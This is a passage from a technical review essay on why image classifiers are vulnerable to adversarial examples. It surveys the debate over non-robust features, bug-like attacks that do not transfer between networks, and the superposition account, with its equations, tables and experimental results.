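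Goh compares this accuracy with 88% and concludes that visible cues explain at least 23.5 of the 88 points. The comparison probably understates the leak, because 88% matches the result Ilyas and colleagues reported for restricted ImageNet, while their CIFAR-10 network scored 63.3%. Guessing gives 10%, so the ten features account for about a quarter of that network's advantage over guessing. This is still a lower bound, because a robust deep network would have more complex features that could also leak.

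The same test on $\hat{\mathcal{D}}_{det}$ gave 6.81%. This is worse than guessing because the visible cues in that dataset point to the wrong class. Goh found it plausible that non-robust features produce most of the 44% accuracy that networks reach on it. Engstrom and colleagues accepted the objection and replied that they had built $\hat{\mathcal{D}}_{det}$ largely because of it.

### What counts as a non-robust feature

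Goh's other comment asks what a useful, non-robust feature might look like. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, considers only linear features, $f(x)=a^{\top}x/\sigma_a$, where $\sigma_a$ is the standard deviation of $a^{\top}x$ across the data. For these, the worst-case usefulness splits into two terms:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]=\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,]-\varepsilon\,\frac{\|a\|_*}{\sigma_a}$$

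With an L2 budget, $\|a\|_*$ is the ordinary length of $a$. Suppose $a$ has length 1 and the budget is 0.25. If the pictures vary along $a$ with a standard deviation of 5, the attack lowers the feature's correlation with the label by only 0.05. If the standard deviation is 0.1, the attack lowers it by 2.5, and since no correlation is above 1, the feature can't be robust.

Goh plotted the robustness and usefulness of the main directions in which CIFAR-10 pictures of trucks and frogs vary. The directions that capture fine detail were less robust but also less useful. No single direction was both fragile and clearly useful, so Goh built features with both properties in two ways.

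One construction is an ensemble of all the fragile directions. Goh added them up, each with the sign that agrees with the label, and many weak correlations combined into a strong one. The average over 10,000 pixels in the model by Tsipras and colleagues works the same way. Goh considers the ensemble closest to what Ilyas and colleagues had in mind.

The other construction is a "contaminated" mixture of a robust, useful feature and a fragile, useless one. For example, the robust direction could have a standard deviation of 5, a correlation of 0.5 with the label and a weight of 0.02. The fragile direction, independent of the first, could have a standard deviation of 0.1, no correlation with the label and a weight of 0.98. The mixture then has a correlation of 0.36 and, at a budget of 0.25, a worst-case value of about −1.4. The definition counts it as useful and non-robust, although all of its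 correlation with the label comes from the robust direction. Such mixtures cannot explain the $\hat{\mathcal{D}}_{det}$ result. Goh accepted that the experiment distinguishes the two constructions, but no one had a definition that distinguished them.

Nakkiran went further and called the definition of non-robust features vacuous. For any robust feature $f$, there is another function $f'$ that gives the same value on every natural picture and a different value on pictures that never occur. The function $f'$ is exactly as useful as $f$, but a small perturbation can reverse its value by moving a picture outside the natural set. Every dataset therefore has non-robust features in this sense, so we learn nothing about a dataset from the fact that it has them. Engstrom and colleagues said that they had designed the framework to describe and predict their experiments, and left a more precise one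 to future research. The experiments can be valid without the definition. But if a network might learn either $f$ or $f'$ from the same photographs, its fragility need not come from the photographs.

### Fine detail and wider notions of robustness

The definition also depends on which changes an attacker may make, and Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer thought researchers had chosen too narrow a set. Their comment treats non-robust features as one case of a familiar problem, networks' reliance on superficial correlations that fail when the pictures change. Networks can use fine detail this way, for example. A photograph filtered to keep only its highest frequencies looks plain gray to people, but networks trained and tested on such pictures still label about half of ImageNet correctly.

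This is good evidence for cues that people can't see, since it involves no attack and no mislabeled data. It does not show that adversarial perturbations use the same cues. Hendrycks and Gilmer also warned that making a model more resistant to small perturbations can make it less resistant to other changes. In one comparison, adversarial training lowered accuracy on foggy pictures from 85.7% to 55.3%.

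Engstrom and colleagues welcomed the high-frequency result as support for their view and agreed that small perturbations are a tiny part of what a network should withstand. They disputed that the point was already well accepted, saying that most researchers had regarded sensitivity to noise as a defect that better models would lose. Mouton and colleagues' results on medical images fit the broader view. Networks trained only on mislabeled adversarial images did barely better than guessing when the test images were blurred, noisy or compressed, except on the chest X-rays.

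Reiichiro Nakano's comment concerns style transfer, which redraws one picture in the style of another by matching the responses they produce inside a network. Style transfer had worked well with VGG, an older network design, but not with ResNets. Nakano found that it does work with an adversarially trained ResNet. Engstrom and colleagues then measured how far a small perturbation could move each layer's output, as a fraction of the usual distance between the outputs for two different pictures. VGG's early layers were almost as stable as the robust ResNet's, although VGG's final labels are not much more robust than an ordinary ResNet's. A network whose labels are not robust can therefore still have layers whose responses correspond to something people see.

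### Learning from a network's mistakes

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a network can learn from wrong labels even when the images are unperturbed. Wallace trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10 for two epochs, reaching 63.1% test accuracy, then used it to label all 50,000 training images and kept only the 18,768 it labeled incorrectly. A new network trained on those images with the incorrect labels scored 49.7% on the real test set.

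The training pictures can even come from a different task. Wallace trained a network to classify handwritten digits with 99.1% accuracy, then used it to label photographs of clothing as digits. It labeled a dress "8", for example. A new network trained only on the clothing photographs and these meaningless labels classified 91.04% of real digits correctly. Rescaling the photographs to match the brightness and contrast of the digits raised the accuracy to 94.5%.

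Wallace calls this distillation, which means training one network on another's outputs so that it picks up what the other has learned. On this view, $\hat{\mathcal{D}}_{det}$ is another way to pass information about the first network to the second, and the perturbations are not special. Wallace also tried a case with nothing real to learn, in which a small network memorized random labels for 32 random points on a plane. He then trained a second network only on adversarial versions of those points, with the labels switched. The second network gave 23 of the 32 original points their original labels, where guessing would give 16. The first network had been trained on these same points, so the result is not comparable to accuracy on new photographs.

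Engstrom and colleagues replied that the second network cannot be copying the first one's weights, because the experiment works across different architectures. They argued that it can only be learning the same features, which is their own hypothesis. For example, a half-trained network might label a horse on grass "frog" because frogs often appear against green. A new network trained on that wrong label learns to associate green with frogs, which helps it classify real photographs. In World 1, a network that copied the first one's features would fail the test.

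The reply is convincing on this point, especially because the labels in Wallace's datasets come from the first network and so contain information about it. A fixed rule sets the labels in $\hat{\mathcal{D}}_{det}$, so information about the first network can enter only through the perturbations. Wallace's result still makes the 43.7% accuracy less surprising, because anything that passes on part of how a good classifier divides up pictures should produce a fairly good classifier.

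Language models show a similar effect, known as subliminal learning. A model that prefers some animal can pass that preference to another model through data, even after researchers remove every explicit reference to the animal. Early results suggested that both models had to start from the same random weights. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found that in base language models, which have had no chat training, the effect also occurs between models with different starting weights, training data and architectures.

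### A geometric explanation without features

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, explain the mislabeling experiment by the shape of the boundary between two classes. Natural pictures occupy a thin sheet in the space of all possible pixel values. The researchers argue that training first pulls the boundary close to this sheet and then forms shallow dimples in the boundary, which in their example passes just below the pictures of cats and just above those of guacamole. An attack moves a picture almost straight off the sheet, going a distance $\varepsilon$ to reach the boundary and another $\varepsilon$ beyond it. This direction has nothing to do with how guacamole looks, so the perturbation resembles noise.

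A second network then trains on the shifted pictures with swapped labels. A cat picture that has moved down by $2\varepsilon$ is labeled "guacamole", so the new boundary has to pass about $\varepsilon$ above it. This puts the new boundary $\varepsilon$ below the sheet, where the first boundary was. An ordinary photograph of a cat is therefore on the "cat" side again, although the second network never saw a cat with the right label.

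Shamir and colleagues say that this does not necessarily contradict the feature account, and the two do overlap. The second network must also correctly classify photographs that neither network trained on, so something in a new photograph must determine whether the boundary lies above or below it. Under Ilyas and colleagues' definition, that regularity would be a useful, non-robust feature. The two accounts disagree about what the perturbation contains. On the feature account, it contains a "cat" pattern that is slightly stronger in natural pictures of cats than in other pictures. If the perturbation instead points straight off the sheet, natural pictures hardly differ in how much of it they contain.

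### Attacks that fool one network but not its siblings

An ordinary attack follows the gradient toward the target class. Planes usually appear against a blue sky, so an attack that turns a dog into a "plane" may make the picture slightly bluer, and blue is a real cue for planes. Nakkiran looked for attacks that leave such cues out. Besides the network under attack, $f$, Nakkiran trained ten more networks of the same design on the same photographs, each from different random starting weights. The search then minimizes

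$$L(f,x',t)+\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}L(f_i,x',y)$$

within the perturbation budget, where $x'$ is the perturbed picture, $t$ the target class, $y$ the true class and $f_1,\dots,f_{10}$ the sibling networks. The first term pushes $f$ toward "plane", while the second keeps the siblings at "dog". Adding blue would mislead the siblings too, so the search has to find a weakness that only $f$ has.

Nakkiran tested whether the resulting images also fooled a new network that was not used in the search, then built a version of $\hat{\mathcal{D}}_{det}$ from each kind of attack and trained new networks on it. The last two columns show the share of ordinary test photographs to which these networks assigned the true label and the share to which they assigned the label that visible cues would suggest under the shifted rule.

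| Attack | Fools the attacked network | Fools a fresh network | After training: true label | After training: shifted label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, L-infinity 8/255 | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, L-infinity 8/255 | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Ordinary, L2 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, L2 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Nakkiran's attacks almost always fool the target network but rarely fool others. Networks trained on the resulting images learn nothing that helps them classify real photographs. Adversarial bugs therefore exist in a realistic setting, and a deliberate search can find many of them. Nakkiran concludes that standard attacks find features, but that both possibilities described by Engstrom and colleagues are real, since some adversarial examples exploit features and others are bugs.

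However, besides keeping plane cues out, the second term may add faint dog cues to a picture whose new label is "plane", because it rewards changes that make the siblings more confident of "dog". A network trained on such pictures would learn to associate dog cues with "plane". The failure to learn is still clear, but misleading cues may have contributed to it as well as missing ones.

The replication with ordinary attacks also qualifies one of the replies. Engstrom and colleagues stressed that networks trained on $\hat{\mathcal{D}}_{det}$ follow the hidden cues more often than the visible ones. This held in their own experiment and, by a small margin, with Nakkiran's L2 attacks, which had five times the budget of theirs. With the L-infinity attacks, the networks followed the hidden cues less often than the visible ones, 23.7% against 40.4%. The 23.7% is still well above guessing, and visible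 cues can't explain it, but which cues the networks follow more often depends on the details of the attack.

Engstrom and colleagues, who accept that such bugs exist, count the result as support for their link between transfer and learning. When they added this dataset to their own comparison of transfer and learning, it fell on the existing trend line. They also used the result to argue against Wallace. If training on enough of a network's outputs were sufficient to recover the network, Nakkiran's images should have worked as well as any others, because their labels are the ones the attacked network gives them. The simple geometric explanation has the same problem, because Nakkiran's perturbations also cross the attacked network's boundary.

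Nakkiran also pointed out that, given the original result, someone who could make invisible changes to a training set could ruin a classifier without changing any labels. Shifting all the labels in $\hat{\mathcal{D}}_{det}$ back by one class gives every picture its correct label again, but each picture still contains an invisible perturbation toward the next class. A network trained on this data should assign real photographs to the preceding class about 43.7% of the time, labeling cats as birds and dogs as deer.

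### Adversarial squares

Nakkiran's last example is a dataset with no fragile direction. Each image is the size of a CIFAR-10 photograph and is either all white (every pixel near $+1$) or all black (every pixel near $-1$). Random noise moves each pixel by up to 0.1, and one label in ten is wrong. A simple linear rule separates black from white even if an attacker moves every pixel by nearly 0.9.

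Nakkiran trained a ResNet on 10,000 of these pictures. The network was robust after one pass through the data. By the time it matched 99.9% of the training labels, including the wrong ones, a change of 0.01 per pixel was enough to flip its answer on almost every test picture. It seems to learn the right rule first and lose its robustness later, when it has to give opposite answers to nearly identical pictures to fit the wrong labels. The pixel noise matters because the network can use it to tell the mislabeled pictures apart.

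*How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) supports this explanation with theory and with experiments on handwritten digits. It reports that when a classifier fits its training set perfectly, its error under attack rises with the share of wrong labels, even though its ordinary accuracy can stay high. Real datasets also contain wrong labels and unusual examples, which may cause part of the fragility of ordinary classifiers.

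Engstrom and colleagues called the squares a neat demonstration of what theory had already predicted. They added that the networks stay robust on this dataset if the labels are clean, so the data matter here too. But wrong labels are not predictive features, and a network that was fragile only because of them would not support the alien-concept reading.

### Features that help with one kind of training

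Ilyas and colleagues judged the usefulness of non-robust features by classification with labels. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested whether the same features help when a network learns without labels. They used three kinds of self-supervised learning. Contrastive learning trains a network to recognize that two altered copies come from the same photograph, masked image modeling trains it to fill in hidden parts of a picture, and a diffusion model learns to remove added noise. The researchers then froze each trained network and fitted a linear classifier to its internal outputs to measure how much class information those outputs held.

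They rebuilt the robust and non-robust CIFAR-10 datasets with Ilyas and colleagues' filtering method, using supervised networks as the filters. For each way of training, they divided a network's accuracy after learning from the filtered pictures by its accuracy after learning from the original photographs. The lowest ratio across the four methods (the three above and ordinary supervised training) was 0.791 for the robust dataset and 0.307 for the non-robust one. With supervised training alone, Ilyas and colleagues' datasets had scored almost the same, at about 0.85 and 0.82. Guessing would score between 0.1 and 0.2, so the non-robust pictures were still somewhat useful, but much less so than the robust ones.

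Li and colleagues then extracted non-robust features from the self-supervised networks. The table gives the CIFAR-10 accuracy of new networks trained on pictures optimized from random noise.

| Features taken from | Supervised | Contrastive | Masked | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive network | 18.7% | 60.0% | 10.1% | 13.7% |
| Masked network | 12.0% | 21.7% | 22.2% | 15.5% |
| Diffusion network | 14.1% | 14.1% | 18.1% | 31.1% |

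Each method did best on its own features, although the contrastive networks got almost as much from the masked network's features as the masked networks did. Adversarial examples followed the same pattern, transferring easily between three supervised architectures but poorly between networks of one architecture trained in different ways. The gap narrows when the attacks are more alike. An attack on the full contrastive objective lowered a contrastive network's classification accuracy from 78.5% only to 70.3%, but a simpler attack, which pushed the internal output away from its original value, lowered it to 33.2%. Li and colleagues accept that the separation is not absolute.

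They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts, comparable to a backdoor. A backdoor is a meaningless mark that someone adds to the training pictures of one class so that a network learns to rely on it. The comparison goes too far, because such a mark does not occur in ordinary photographs, whereas the cues in the 2019 experiments helped networks label unaltered photographs. The correlations between those cues and the labels are therefore real, whether or not another training method uses them.

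The test also puts non-robust features at a disadvantage. A picture in the non-robust dataset still looks like the unrelated photograph from which the optimization started. If that photograph shows a truck and the added pattern is typical of frogs, a network trained without labels will mostly learn about trucks, because nothing in its training singles out the faint frog pattern. The robust pictures visibly resemble the class on their label, so self-supervised networks can learn about that class without the label. Low scores may therefore partly reflect how poorly the non-robust cues stand out rather than how little information they contain.

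The results do undermine the idea that these cues amount to an alternative concept of a cat. We would expect a concept to help with several tasks, such as naming a cat and completing a picture of one, but the cues that supervised networks find seem useful mainly for choosing among labels.

### Sorting adversarial examples by what they change

If some adversarial examples use features and others are bugs, one can ask how common each kind is. Crawford and colleagues answer this with a group of four networks of the same design as the one under attack, trained in the same way from different random starting weights. Let $\tilde f(x)$ be the average of the probabilities they assign to picture $x$. The researchers compare this average before and after the attack:

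$$JS_\Delta=\frac{JS\big(\tilde f(x_{src})\,\|\,\tilde f(x_{adv})\big)}{\rho_{y_{src},\,y_{adv}}}$$

Here $x_{src}$ is the original picture and $x_{adv}$ the adversarial one. $JS$ is the Jensen–Shannon distance, a measure of how much two lists of probabilities differ, which is zero only if they are identical. The divisor $\rho$ is the average distance between natural pictures of the two classes involved:

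$$\rho_{y_{src},\,y_{adv}}=\mathbb{E}\big[JS\big(\tilde f(x_1)\,\|\,\tilde f(x_2)\big)\big],\qquad x_1\text{ from class }y_{src},\ x_2\text{ from class }y_{adv}$$

Without the divisor, networks that are more confident in general would produce larger values. If an attack turns a dog into a "cat" and $JS_\Delta$ is 1, the other networks' outputs change as much as they would if a real cat replaced the dog. A value near 0 means their outputs barely change, so the attack exploits a quirk of one network.

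Crawford and colleagues checked the measure against two other signs of real features, one of which was whether networks could learn from the attacks. They repeated Nakkiran's experiment and found that networks trained on attacks that do not transfer scored 7.8% with shifted labels and 11.3% with random ones, while those trained on ordinary attacks scored 33.4% and 62.0%.

The other was stability under the random flips, crops, small rotations and color changes used in training. Training on altered copies teaches a network to rely on cues that survive the alterations. After such changes, 95.1% of ordinary adversarial examples still received the label the attacker wanted. Only 3.9% of the examples made by Nakkiran's method did, and 85.7% reverted to the original picture's label. Nakkiran's method pushes the sibling networks' predictions toward the true class, which may help explain why so many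 examples reverted. But the push did not stop the attack from working on unaltered pictures, where it succeeded 98.1% of the time.

The share of bug-like attacks depends on the perturbation budget. The table shows what share of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 networks had $JS_\Delta$ below 0.10, the most bug-like range. It includes networks trained by sharpness-aware minimization, which resembles adversarial training but perturbs the network's weights instead of the pixels.

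| L-infinity budget | Standard training | Sharpness-aware | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | – | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | – | 3.5% |

Most successful attacks on an ordinary network are bugs when the budget is very small, but almost none are at 8/255, a common budget in this research. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, the share of bugs likewise fell from 34.7% at 3/255 to 1.2% at 16/255. Exploiting a quirk seems to take less change than altering a predictive cue, but when the budget allows both, gradient-based attacks mostly alter cues.

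Sharpness-aware minimization gives the best evidence that bugs and fragile features are separate weaknesses. It cut the share of bugs by more than half at the smaller budgets but left the features as fragile as under standard training. The smallest L2 change that altered the predictive cues averaged 0.38 with both methods, compared with 1.61 with adversarial training.

The measure counts anything that networks of the same design share, including a shared mistake, so a high value does not prove that a perturbation contains a real cue. The cutoff of 0.10 is also strict. Only about half of Nakkiran's ordinary attacks at 8/255 made a fresh network predict the target label, although by Crawford and colleagues' measure nearly all attacks of that size move the other networks to some degree. Many adversarial examples probably combine a weak shared cue with something specific to the attacked network.

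The same method helps explain why networks trained on the robust dataset $\hat{\mathcal{D}}_R$ are still vulnerable to stronger attacks. Li and colleagues found that supervised networks trained on it kept only about 12% accuracy under a stronger attack with an L-infinity budget of 4/255, and contrastive networks trained on a similar dataset kept almost none. They inferred that robust features alone do not make a network robust. At 8/255, Crawford and colleagues' network trained on the robust dataset was right 2.0% of the time, while an adversarially trained one was right 61.6% of the time. But more than 90% of the successful attacks on the first network scored above 0.10, so bugs were not the main problem. When the researchers used this network as a filter to make another dataset, the pictures looked like those from an ordinary network's filter. The network had apparently relied on fragile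 cues again, which suggests that the robust dataset did not completely exclude them.

### Fragile cues that mislead on ordinary photographs

All of these experiments measure what fragile cues do on average or after an attack. In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues published a comparison of networks on unaltered photographs. They call the photographs that only the adversarially trained network labels correctly the "jammed" set. Across 17 adversarially trained networks, this set made up 3.1% to 5.3% of the ImageNet test photographs.

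The way the set was selected partly explains why the ordinary network correctly labels almost a third of the jammed photographs once a filter removes their fine detail. The set includes only photographs that the ordinary network gets wrong, so changing its answers can only raise its score. On photographs that both networks had labeled correctly, the same filter lowered accuracy from 100% to 85.1%. A stronger filter lowered accuracy to 23.7% on photographs that only the ordinary network had labeled correctly, as one would expect if its success there depended on fine detail.

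The misleading detail does not signal the wrong class independently of the photograph it came from. Zhang and colleagues combined the fine detail of jammed photographs with the coarse structure of photographs that both networks label correctly. Only 0.17% of the combinations received the jammed photograph's wrong label. Taking a jammed photograph apart and putting it back together preserved the wrong label 99.9% of the time, so the procedure itself does not explain the result. The coarse structure of the new photograph may have outweighed a weak cue, but the result still fits poorly with the idea that a faint "cat" texture means "cat" wherever it appears.

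Trimming 2% from the edges removed 738 of the 2,140 jammed photographs from the set and added 873 others. When the sets for two different architectures were combined, typically less than 15% of the photographs belonged to both. Whether a photograph misleads a network therefore depends on the network and the exact framing as well as on what the photograph shows. Two ordinary networks trained from different starting weights would also disagree about some photographs. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many, so it is unclear how much of the jammed set is due to fragile cues and how much is due to ordinary variation between trained networks.

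## How overlapping internal features can produce strange maximizing inputs

Crawford and colleagues found that most successful attacks limited to very small perturbations exploit quirks of a single network. One possible source is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap and interfere. If so, a search can raise the "cat" logit by adding faint traces of many things unrelated to cats.

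Ilyas and colleagues use "feature" to mean any function of the picture. Researchers who study the inside of networks use the word slightly differently, usually to mean a property that the network represents, such as a curve or a floppy ear. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues had in mind a property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron, though they did not insist on this definition.

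### Five features in two dimensions

The outputs of a layer's $m$ neurons define a point in $m$-dimensional space. A common assumption is that each feature has its own direction in this space, and that the layer's output is the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by its strength. At most $m$ directions can all be perpendicular to each other, but the number that can be nearly perpendicular grows exponentially with $m$. A network can therefore store many more than $m$ features if their directions overlap slightly. These overlaps cause little interference if the features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, because few features are present at once.

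Elhage and colleagues studied this in a small network that compresses $n$ features into $m<n$ dimensions and then reconstructs them:

$$h = Wx,\qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h+b)=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}Wx+b)$$

Here $x$ lists the strengths of the features, column $W_i$ of the matrix $W$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $b$ is a learned offset called the bias. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The dot product $W_i\cdot W_j$ measures how much feature $j$ leaks into the reconstruction of feature $i$. Training reduces the squared difference between $x$ and $x'$.

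With two features and one dimension, the network can point the features in opposite directions, so that $h=x_1-x_2$. If only one feature is present, ReLU passes it to the right output and blocks it from the other. If both are present, they cancel. When each feature independently occurs in one input in ten, both occur in only one input in a hundred. A network without ReLU gains nothing from this arrangement, so it stores only the $m$ most important features.

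With five features and two dimensions, 90% sparsity led the network to arrange the features as a pentagon, with neighboring directions 72 degrees apart. Suppose each direction has a squared length of 1.447 and each bias is −0.447. If feature 1 is present alone at full strength, the network correctly outputs 1 for it and 0 for every other feature. If instead only its two neighbors are present at full strength, their directions add up to a vector that points exactly along feature 1. The network then outputs 0.45 for feature 1 and 0 for everything else, so the reconstruction contains only feature 1, which was absent from the input. This error adds little to the training loss because the combination is rare, but an attacker can create that input on purpose.

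### How small overlaps add up

Suppose a target feature overlaps with 100 others by 0.1 each. If a natural picture contains three of the others at full strength, they add 0.3 to the target's reading, and a bias of −0.3 cancels this. An attacker can raise all 100 by a tenth of their normal strength, which raises the target's reading by $100\times0.1\times0.1=1$, as much as the target itself would at full strength. If the 100 directions are perpendicular to each other, the small changes add up to exactly the target's direction, so they affect every later layer just as the target would. Real overlaps can be positive or negative, so their effects partly cancel in natural pictures, but an attacker can raise the features with positive overlaps and lower the others.

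How much this helps the attacker depends on how the perturbation budget measures size. Suppose the attacker can change the features directly. Under an L-infinity budget of 0.1, raising all 101 features moves the target's reading by 1.1, which is 11 times the effect of raising the target alone. Under an L2 budget, the best attack is only about 1.4 times as strong as raising the target alone, because changing 100 features by 0.1 each has an L2 size of 1.

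A search that follows the gradient would raise each overlapping feature in proportion to its overlap, so the result would contain weak traces of a hundred unrelated patterns. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, give this as the reason perturbations look like noise. They add that an attacker can exploit overlaps at every layer, so the errors accumulate. On this account, a network might represent cats quite well, and the noise in the image would come from other features that share space with "cat". A different optimization method might change how the picture looks, but the overlaps would remain. The experiments so far test this idea on attacks that can change an input only by a limited amount, and a search that starts from noise may also depend on other things.

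### Changing the overlap in toy networks

Elhage and colleagues attacked their toy networks with an L2 budget of a tenth of the average input's length. ReLU outputs are mostly zero when features are very sparse, which hides the gradient, so they calculated the best attack on each feature directly from $W^{\top}W$. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed. It closely followed the number of features per dimension, which they measured as

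$$\frac{\|W\|_F^2}{m}$$

The numerator is the sum of the squared weights. It roughly counts the stored features, because a feature's direction has a length of about 1 if the feature is stored and about 0 if it is dropped. More training data would not necessarily help, since the best network for sparse data uses superposition. The researchers were still hesitant to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice.

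This measure depends on the scale of the weights. In a ReLU network without biases, doubling a layer's weights quadruples the measure but leaves the predicted class unchanged, so the measure is unsuitable for ordinary classifiers. This problem does not undermine the toy result, because the toy network uses the same weights to compress and to reconstruct, and doubling them would spoil the reconstruction. Elhage and colleagues also had a measure for individual features that does not depend on scale, and it broadly agreed with this one.

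A harder objection is that the result is a correlation, and the number of features the network stores is an obvious confounder. Sparser data lead the network to store more features, which may give an attacker more to exploit even if overlap is not the cause.

Gorton and Lewis tested how superposition affects vulnerability to attack, and how training against attacks affects superposition. They trained 30 toy networks to store 100 features in 20 dimensions, and varied how sparse the features were to change the amount of superposition. Vulnerability to an ordinary gradient attack rose with superposition, except for a dip where the features formed opposite pairs. The leak between opposite features is negative, so ReLU can block it. They then trained networks on an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs. At the same sparsity, these networks stored fewer features per dimension and were harder to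 fool. In one pair of networks they examined closely, features overlapped about twice as much on average in the ordinary network as in the robust one. The robust networks were also often more robust than their amount of superposition would suggest, so which features overlap seems to matter too.

Both interventions change the number of stored features as well as the overlap, so they do not fully remove the confounder. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) came closer to separating the two. Each input in their toy task lists evidence for $k$ classes, and the correct answer is the class with the most evidence. A linear network must pass this information through $m$ dimensions. The researchers could recalculate the correct answer after an attack, so they knew that a successful attack had caused a mistake.

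With as many dimensions as classes, the network learned perpendicular directions and none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded. Changing the network's answer required changing the correct answer too. With the number of dimensions $m$ fixed, accuracy under attack fell as the number of classes rose. When the researchers forced one class's direction to stay perpendicular to all the others, attacks between the remaining classes did not alter that class's inputs. The network still represented the class, so this result suggests that the vulnerability comes from overlap rather than from the number of features.

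### Why attacks on overlaps can transfer

In this linear network, the best L2 attack from class $s$ to class $t$ is

$$\delta \propto W_e^{\top}(w_t-w_s)$$

where $W_e$ maps the input into the $m$ dimensions and $w_s$ and $w_t$ are the directions from which the network reads the two classes. The attack changes the evidence for every class whose direction has something in common with $w_t-w_s$, including classes that have nothing to do with either $s$ or $t$. Standard gradient attacks matched the formula closely, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 (1 would be a perfect match), while random directions scored about 0. The match is less surprising than it sounds, because the formula is the gradient of the difference between the two logits.

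The formula depends only on how the directions line up with each other. If one network's directions are a rotated copy of another's, the same attack works best against both. Stevinson and colleagues therefore predicted that attacks would transfer when the training data pushed separately trained networks toward the same arrangement. They tested this by changing which classes' evidence tended to appear together.

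| Evidence in the training data | Arrangement in separately trained networks | Attacks that transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Independent for each class | Varies freely | 5% |
| Appears in pairs of classes | Partly fixed | 33% |
| Appears together for neighbors in a ring of classes | Nearly identical | 98% |

Attacks can therefore transfer between networks that share only a pattern of interference, which makes transfer even weaker evidence for the alien-concept reading. Differences in how features overlap in each network might also explain why Nakkiran's attacks fool one network but not others trained similarly, although Stevinson and colleagues' experiments do not test this directly.

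### Evidence from image classifiers

Overlap is unavoidable in some ordinary networks. The image network ResNet-18 computes 1,000 ImageNet logits from 512 numbers, so its class directions can't all be perpendicular. Stevinson and colleagues inserted a narrow layer just before the logits in vision transformers. For each successful attack, they compared how far the perturbation moved each class's logit with what the overlaps between class directions predicted. They left out the source and target classes because any successful attack would have to move those logits. An attack that changed the classification from truck to car also lowered the "horse" logit and raised the "ship" logit, as predicted.

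On CIFAR-10, the correlation between the predicted and measured pushes was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, it was 0.61 with 20 dimensions and 0.34 with 100. The correlation for two dimensions is probably high partly because an attack confined to a plane has few ways to move from one class toward another. With ten dimensions for ten classes, attacks still succeeded, but overlaps between the class directions predicted little about them.

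The researchers found the same pattern without a narrow layer. They increased weight decay, a penalty on large weights, until six directions rather than 29 captured 95% of the variation in the network's internal output. The correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. They conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial vulnerability. Their main tests cover only the directions that determine the logits, and overlaps in earlier layers might matter more.

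To study earlier layers, researchers first have to find the features, often with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's output from a small number of active features. Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on ResNet-18s that other researchers had adversarially trained on ImageNet with L2 budgets from 0 to 5. For the same number of active features, the autoencoders rebuilt the more robust networks' outputs more accurately. Gorton and Lewis infer that these networks had less superposition and say they know of no other explanation. But a robust network that ignores fine detail might produce less varied outputs, which would be easier to rebuild even if its features overlapped just as much.

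They also found that a multi-step attack raised the average number of active features in the last stage of the network from 126 to 351, as expected if attacks work by activating many features at once. A weaker one-step attack raised it only to 128. They could not change the amount of superposition in a real network to see whether its robustness changed, because no method exists for doing so. Their ResNet-18 results therefore suggest that making a network robust reduces superposition, but not that superposition had made it vulnerable.

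Even the first of these effects is uncertain. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, used sparse autoencoders to estimate a layer's number of effective features:

$$F=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big)$$

where $p_i$ is feature $i$'s share of the total activation. Four equally active features give $F=4$, but if one of the four accounts for 97% of the activation and the others for 1% each, $F$ is only about 1.2. Dividing $F$ by the number of neurons gives the amount of superposition.

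Adversarial training tended to reduce the number of effective features in narrow networks and on harder tasks, and to increase it in wide networks and on easier tasks. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half of their effective features, while the deep layers ended up with up to four times the original number. In a version a quarter as wide, the increase disappeared. ImageNet is a harder task than CIFAR-10, so this result and Gorton and Lewis's could both be right. Both results depend on how well the autoencoders find the real features, and Bereska and colleagues recommend using their numbers only for comparison. If robust networks can have more superposition than ordinary ones, though, the total amount of superposition cannot determine robustness.

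Another objection comes from the shape of networks. In *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2022) adversarially trained more than 1,200 networks and found that, for the same amount of computation, deep and narrow networks were more robust than shallow and wide ones. If narrow layers force features to overlap more, and overlap makes networks easier to fool, the deep and narrow networks should have been less robust.

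A defender of the superposition account can reply that networks with the same features and the same number of neurons should have about the same amount of superposition, whatever their shape. But to carry the same information about a picture, a narrow layer has to hold more of it per neuron than a wide one. The result is weak evidence either way. Every network in the comparison was adversarially trained, which itself changes superposition, and the earlier studies that Huang and colleagues cite disagree about the effects of depth and width.

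### How superposition relates to non-robust features

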